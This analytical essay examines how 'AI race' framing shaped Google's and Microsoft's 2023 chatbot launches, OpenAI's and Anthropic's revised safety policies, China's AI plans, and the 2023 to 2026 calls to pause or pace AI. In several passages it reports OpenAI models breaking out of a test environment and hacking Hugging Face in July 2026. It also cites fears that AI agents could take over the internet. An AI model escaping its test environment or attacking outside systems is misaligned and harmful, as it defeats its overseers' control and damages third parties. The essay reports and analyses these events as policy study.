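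The Times also described an internal Google slide presentation in a January 2023 article, reprinted by Khaleej Times. Google had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. It also planned to let development teams do some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. For chatbot search, its priorities were accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it set a lower standard and would try to curb problems such as hate and toxicity rather than prevent them.

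Google reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, told Wired that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", Quartz reported. Google released the result, Bard, to some users on March 21, 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT came out.

One employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story drawing on 18 current and former workers, includes both comments. Two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Jen Gennai, who directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people who spoke to the Times. Gennai said that reviewers were not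 supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document.

Google's hurry is well documented. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had instructed the executives who review new technology: "This is the company priority." The effect on testing is less clear, because none of these accounts gives the number of days Google spent testing Bard, or would have spent if ChatGPT had failed. They document a faster approval process and an overruled objection, and much of the detail comes from unhappy employees who talked to reporters.

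### Microsoft, Bing and the dance

Microsoft began hurrying to deploy AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That summer, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried OpenAI's newest model, decided the technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it. Ethics staff had already warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and it laid off the rest the following March. ChatGPT's success cannot explain the decisions Microsoft made before the release, and neither can rivalry with OpenAI, which was Microsoft's partner.

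OpenAI told Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot anyway on February 7, 2023, and users soon received false and bizarre answers. Nadella defended the launch by saying that Microsoft had first built a "safety harness" and that some problems appear only in real use, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*. Microsoft may well have done months of safety work that OpenAI still thought was too little. Nobody has published how much longer OpenAI wanted.

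In the week of the launch, Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023). But Fortune's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023) reports that Google had announced Bard on February 6, the day before Microsoft's event. The code red and the Green Lane came even earlier, so Google was already reacting when Nadella spoke, and his remark could have affected only the last six weeks before Bard's release. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reports that he later called this kind of talk "exuberance".

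A private email is better evidence of race thinking at Microsoft. In March 2023, the technology executive Sam Schillace wrote that when the industry turns to a new technology, the first company to launch wins in the long run just because it started earlier, and that a lead of weeks could be enough. He concluded that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that Microsoft could fix later. This would be good advice if second place were worth almost nothing. Schillace sent the email after the Bing launch, so it cannot explain the launch, and his prediction was poor. Google released Bard six weeks after the Bing chatbot, and two years later its Gemini models were among the top-ranked chatbots, though a company with less money might not have recovered.

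Meta also faced pressure to hurry, with employees circulating memos that urged faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023) quotes Sam Altman calling Google's recalibration "disappointing" and promising that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Two years later, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

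### OpenAI's rules about rivals

A promise made in an interview is easy to forget, which is one reason to write rules down. Three of the best-known written rules changed as follows.

| Rule | Earlier version | Later version | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assist it (2018) | New principles omit the promise, but the charter stays online (2026) | None given for the omission |
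| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards (2023) | Release more dangerous models if safeguards are sufficient; possibly lower safeguards if a rival lacks them (2025) | A rival's unsafe model limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Promise delays only if Anthropic is well ahead or its rivals are careful (2026) | Pausing alone could let careless developers set the pace |

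In its charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI used the race frame here to justify stopping, though it is usually used to justify continuing. But OpenAI would judge for itself which projects were value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

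*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside. OpenAI left the charter on its website and did not announce that it had withdrawn the clause, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that the company would no longer step aside. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a pause, but it would not oblige OpenAI to give up its own project.

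Altman promised to explain changes in OpenAI's principles but gave no reason for this one. He does argue that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence, and a merger of two leading projects would concentrate control further. It is also harder for OpenAI to stop competing now that it has many investors and customers than when it was a small laboratory in 2018.

In the same document, Altman gives a reason for early release that does not depend on rivals. He calls OpenAI's hesitation over publishing GPT-2 in 2019 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each level of capability so that society can adapt before the next. This reasoning supports releasing in steps but does not establish how long the steps should be.

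The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

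The reasoning holds when the danger is a criminal who can switch to the rival's model. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable, or if the danger is that the model escapes control, since a second uncontrolled model adds a new danger. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum, and an even more careless release would lower it again.

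Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but a less prominent passage may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release can therefore influence an ordinary decision about safeguards without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves so much open about the level of assurance.

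In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

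So a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but it is doubtful that the written rule made it do so. Fortune (2026) later reported OpenAI's explanation that the pause was a response to the hacking incident, while the evidence about Astra led to further security restrictions. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still promising to revise the framework after Astra may have reached that level.

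### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's key line, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

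Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without that requirement. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one:

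- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay for as long as it needs to, unless it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match their precautions.

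Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* correctly reports that Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, but its narrower promises remain in place. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment.

Neither promise covers what people usually mean by a race, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes full precautions when it is far ahead and cuts them when a rival is close. Anthropic's policy does not call for cutting precautions in a close race, but it no longer obliges the company to delay.

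Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting at least partly on a forecast of competitive pressure. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

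Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in its announcement. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act. It added that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models. On this last point, it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

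That last difficulty would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. A company that is not allowed to train a model until it has a safeguard that is not yet possible has to stop, perhaps for years. Competition helps explain why Anthropic was unwilling to accept that.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which competition gives companies reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. The phrase still frames companies as racing, but over the strength of their safeguards.

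Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of its own, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union. But others also promoted the idea. METR, a research group that tests AI models, developed it and pitched it to companies in 2023, as one of its collaborators recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The British government also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI and Google might have written similar documents without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later.

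Exceptions can spread between AI companies' safety policies, as rules do. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 clause closely resembles that footnote, though OpenAI may not have copied it.

The policy's record under pressure is mixed. Anthropic says it forced the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Earlier lapses were small. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted to finishing one set of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the 2025 safeguards came at "reasonable costs", but it then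 rewrote the policy before the more expensive levels applied.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and METR's former collaborator writes that the aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which did not require ironclad promises. This is a fair defence of the policy as a way to motivate Anthropic's own staff. It is a weaker defence of the policy as a way to encourage a race to the top, because a rival deciding whether to be careful needs to know whether Anthropic would stop.

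### Internal evidence that would separate words from competition

Google would have had commercial reasons to release a chatbot quickly in 2023 even if nobody had called AI a race. Search was a $149 billion business, and Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. Race language had a separate effect only if it led people to accept more risk than these potential losses justified, for instance by convincing them that a few weeks would decide the outcome.

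Estimates of the cost of delay would help most in judging whether competition or language about winning led Google to hurry. If its executives calculated what another month of testing Bard would cost and decided it was too much, they were responding to competition. If they never made an estimate, or made a low one and hurried anyway, the language is a more likely cause. Dated drafts of the release schedule could show whether dates moved after news about customers or after a speech about winning. Google's plans for 2023 also included a wallpaper maker for its phones, which hardly competed with ChatGPT. If the Green Lane cut review of such products as much as it cut review of ChatGPT's competitors, that would suggest a general mood of urgency, although a wallpaper maker may not need much review.

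Anthropic's board papers from before February 2026 might show whether directors had a particular rival in mind, how far they expected it to get during a pause, and whether they would have kept the old rule if they had expected it to gain only a few weeks. Some future evidence of this kind should be public. If Anthropic now cites the risks from other companies' models to help justify going ahead with a dangerous model, it has to publish an analysis of those competitors and how they affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board must also approve the report.

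## AI as an ordinary technology

People who compare AI to electricity or the internet think it could change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, as companies, schools and governments work out how to use it. Unlike people who call AI a race, who usually treat AGI as the finish line, they don't expect one. Their view gives a country less reason to hurry to build AGI first and more reason to put existing AI to use quickly.

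The comparison separates how fast developers build more capable AI from how fast everyone else starts using it, which the race frame treats as a single pace. A RAND paper goes further and lists five races, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. The races are to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, and to manage its risks.

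### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of this view. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on institutions as well as on the technology. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing new methods, such as language models; turning those methods into products; and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy.

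"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example of how slowly a new technology can take effect. American factories showed little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The danger of errors can also slow development. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on public roads.

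Generative AI seems to have spread faster than the personal computer. Forty percent of American adults used it within two years, compared with 20 percent within three years for the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each technology. Those objections are fair, but AI will probably spread through office work faster than the 40-year delay for electricity would suggest, since an accountant can try AI on a computer she already has. The case for slow diffusion is stronger in medicine or transport, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators already set the pace of adoption.

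### Policies for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so they want governments to concentrate on how it is used. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as stronger computer security, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, bans on open-weight models and export controls. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect such restrictions to become harsher over time and still fail.

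They also want governments to help AI spread by training workers, opening government data and improving the electricity grid. Regulation can speed up deployment too. In 2000, Congress made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce. The Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, and the number of registered drones rose rapidly.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly, despite talk of a race to build it. They argue that a country that lowers its standards mostly hurts itself, just as a hospital that installs a faulty system harms its own patients. They compare this with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations. The argument applies only to accidents in civilian uses. Their essay leaves out military AI and treats deliberate attacks separately, although one country's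 haste is most dangerous to others in those cases.

### Their answer to the gains of 2026

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told new readers that they might have misunderstood the essay, because its thesis did not depend on models improving slowly. This made it easier for the two writers to accept later progress. In May 2026, Google said a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work alone on some tasks for very long periods.

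By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a research organisation to study why capable AI does or doesn't change society. They still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology.

AI research is a harder case for the view that AI is an ordinary technology, because the people who build AI are also among the first to adopt it. If AI speeds up AI research, faster adoption in that industry means faster development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report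 and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

In a September 2026 post, Narayanan argued that AI can do nearly all of a task without speeding up the whole process by much. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote almost all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, he wrote, but they release software only moderately faster and still need people. This precedent is useful, but doubling the pace of progress at a leading AI company would be more than a moderate speedup. Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is wise because new models could overturn the result within months.

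Their position has narrowed in two ways. In 2025, they wrote that their argument for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI. He also said that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. On regulation, the original essay favored regulating how people use AI over how companies develop it. In September, however, Narayanan considered a limit on development, calling fully automated self-improvement a better target for regulation than the size of a training run.

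### What China's plans say about adoption

Chinese officials often describe AI in similar terms. The country's top economic planning agency compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the People's Daily, according to Transformer. In August 2025, a month after the American AI Action Plan, the State Council (2025) published its policy for the AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy sets targets for adoption but no goal for AGI. It calls for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

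Those targets may be easier to meet than they sound. The State Council did not specify what the percentages are a share of, and its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI built in. China could make much of the required progress as people replace their old phones, even if factories did not change how they work. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a technology and using it.

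Adoption is uneven. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes that driverless taxis have expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, while the United States has allowed commercial services in only six. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites data from a state-backed Chinese think tank that put China's rate of cloud computing use at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

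A shortage of chips could explain why China favours adoption over a race to AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, and that widespread adoption suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data. However, China published a similar "Internet+" plan in 2015, seven years before the American chip controls, so the shortage probably reinforced an existing preference.

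### Evidence that China also wants AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI. Government language also shifted in March 2026, when the five-year plan cautiously mentioned AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, and found it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. He wrote for DigiChina that both plans present AI as crucial to strategic competition, and that the Chinese plan uses military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

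The plan also supports building more capable systems. In Euclera's English translation, it calls for high-performance AI chips, new model designs and, under brain science, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". It also proposes exploring very large computing clusters. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

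Analysts disagree about whether Beijing sees AI as similar to other general-purpose technologies. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasizes broad deployment and says that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology". The term "AGI" makes Beijing's view harder to interpret, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and need not mean a system that outperforms people at everything. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so when they say they are pursuing AGI, they may not mean larger language models.

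Spending is better evidence than vocabulary, although the available comparisons are rough. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, according to Transformer. That is less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and a tiny fraction of what American companies spend on data centres. But these figures cover companies, and China supports technology in other ways. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted for DigiChina that loans to small and medium-sized Chinese technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025. Most of that lending probably had nothing to do with frontier models.

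Low spending could also reflect a lack of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. Overall, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants strong models, its own chips and widespread use of AI, but is not running a crash programme to build AGI. An American official could reasonably worry about that combination of goals without believing that China is racing to AGI.

### Winning by spreading American technology

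Some of President Trump's advisers also played down AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks defined winning the AI race as having the world run on American technology. That definition made market share the goal instead of AGI, but it still treated AI as a race.

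This view supported exports of chips such as Nvidia's H20. Sacks also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export limits to push China into making its own. Within the United States, the same view favours rapid adoption, and the AI Action Plan called for the government, especially the Pentagon, to buy AI faster.

The journalist Derek Thompson also linked the label to chip sales. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he asked whether AI is normal and said he could understand a plan that treats it as normal and lets Nvidia export powerful chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor are less committed to exports than this suggests. They doubt that controls can keep dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months, but in May 2026 they called chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

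Chips are an awkward case for anyone who wants to separate building from adopting, because companies use them for both.

| Policy | Likely effect on building AI | Likely effect on using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability rules for AI products | Small | Faster |
| Training for workers | Small | Faster |
| Review of models before release | Small, if training continues | Slower at first |
| Limits on fully automated AI research | Slower | Small at first |
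| Sales of advanced chips to China | Faster in China | Faster in China |

The importance of adoption can even be a reason not to sell chips to China. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that in past technological revolutions, the countries that gained power were those that spread a technology through their economies, not those that invented it. If he is right, selling China the chips to run AI in its factories helps it in the contest that matters most. Sacks could answer that China would then depend on American suppliers, but China's five-year plan calls for domestic AI chips, so that dependence may not last.

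It is hard to say how much the frame contributed to the exports, because Nvidia wanted the sales regardless of what anyone believed about AGI. Most clearly, the frame gave officials who wanted to beat China a reason to approve the exports.

### If progress is abrupt

The main objection is that governments which expect decades of gradual change will be unprepared if AI improves suddenly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Others who expect rapid diffusion argue that an AGI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. In that case, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AI adoption, because generators could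 not help people redesign their factories.

Harm can also spread faster than useful adoption. A hospital may need years to change how it works, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. Their May 2026 reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, limits the slow-diffusion argument to jobs and the economy. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

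Development can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, before anyone had deployed them. The 2025 essay predicted that a badly behaved system would fail early tests before an organisation trusted it with anything important. The incident is hard to reconcile with that prediction because the models caused harm during the test they failed.

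Narayanan and Kapoor answer the main objection by arguing that resilience helps whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt. Hospitals with better computer security are safer from human hackers, from hackers with AI, and from an AI that nobody controls. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder with or without a chatbot's help. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejects the "normal" label but writes that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, since defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers speed up.

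But this reply covers only some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose. In the original essay, they concede that promoting competition and releasing open-weight models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is harder with open-weight models than with funding, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

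Resilience also takes time. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government is bad at this and has done little so far. They consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild intervention that, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They published that judgement on May 21, 2026, the day Trump called off the signing of his order.

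## Calls to pause in 2023 and to pace in 2026

In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. In September 2026, all three said that AI development should slow down. By then campaigners had mostly switched from "pause" to "pace", but the models had also become far more capable, and some had hacked outside organisations during tests. The change of wording is only one possible reason why the three supported slowing down.

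### Two texts from 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

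The signatories described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and gave this as a reason to stop. They did not mention China. They wrote that they were asking for a pause only in the training of ever-larger models, not in AI development generally, so their request was narrower than the title suggested.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed it. It was easier for them to sign than the March letter because it contained no specific demands, so a company could agree with it and still start its largest training run.

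### What followed in 2023

No company released a model that was clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but that does not show that the letter caused a pause. A gap of six months between leading models was normal, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. Google told developers in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and it released the largest version the following February. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so he was probably describing OpenAI's existing plans.

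Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out, and the company released its first chatbot in November. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone.

Governments responded more visibly than companies. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first international AI safety summit on June 7, eight days after the extinction statement. He had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, so the statement was probably part of a longer effort to persuade him. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to cooperate on research into the risks, but none agreed to slow AI development.

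President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit. Its main reporting rule covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The warnings may have helped draw his attention to AI, along with ChatGPT's popularity and a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching the film.

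The campaigns of 2023 probably changed what officials talked about and helped create institutions that test models, but there is little sign that they delayed any frontier model.

### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this statement. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser.

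The prohibition on superintelligence would end when its conditions were met, which could take decades, whereas the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended on a known date whether or not safety had improved. The prohibition was narrower than the pause in one respect, because companies could keep training more powerful models as long as they stayed below superintelligence. But the signatories did not say where that line was, or who would decide that a company was about to cross it. The later proposals dropped the prohibition but kept the idea that safety should determine the timing.

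### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories so far include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

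This is a request for the ability to slow down, and someone who thought AI was progressing at the right speed could support it. The signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, added that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That could matter a great deal if AI companies face a trust dilemma, but much less if they face a prisoner's dilemma.

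On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

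His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

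Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

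This argument works well for laboratory research but is weaker for everything else. Amodei also writes that society should have more time for public deliberation. That was true in 2023 too, and Congress, safety institutes and outside evaluators could have used the time even without a more dangerous model to study. A separate objection is that a six-month pause might have been too short to help them much.

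Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in a nine-hour period. Hassabis also supported the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. None of these endorsements included a date or a number, which may be why they came so quickly.

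### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Trump calling the danger "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

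The race frame was prominent in this refusal, but Trump might have refused without it. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down is a waste of time even for a country with no rivals. Trump had also favoured light regulation since he took office, and he thinks AI is good for the economy. It is hard to know which of these reasons his refusal depended on.

David Sacks objected on other grounds, writing on September 13 that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back newer rivals. He told companies frightened of their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suggested a selfish motive, since an AI company could face enormous damages claims if its product enabled a serious cyberattack.

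Sacks is right that each company can slow down alone, as OpenAI had shown a month earlier when it paused some of its training. But companies may well need permission to slow down together. An agreement between rivals to limit output can be illegal under American competition law, even if their motives are good, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The July signatories also said they wanted coordination because a company slowing down alone would fall behind, which Sacks's advice doesn't address.

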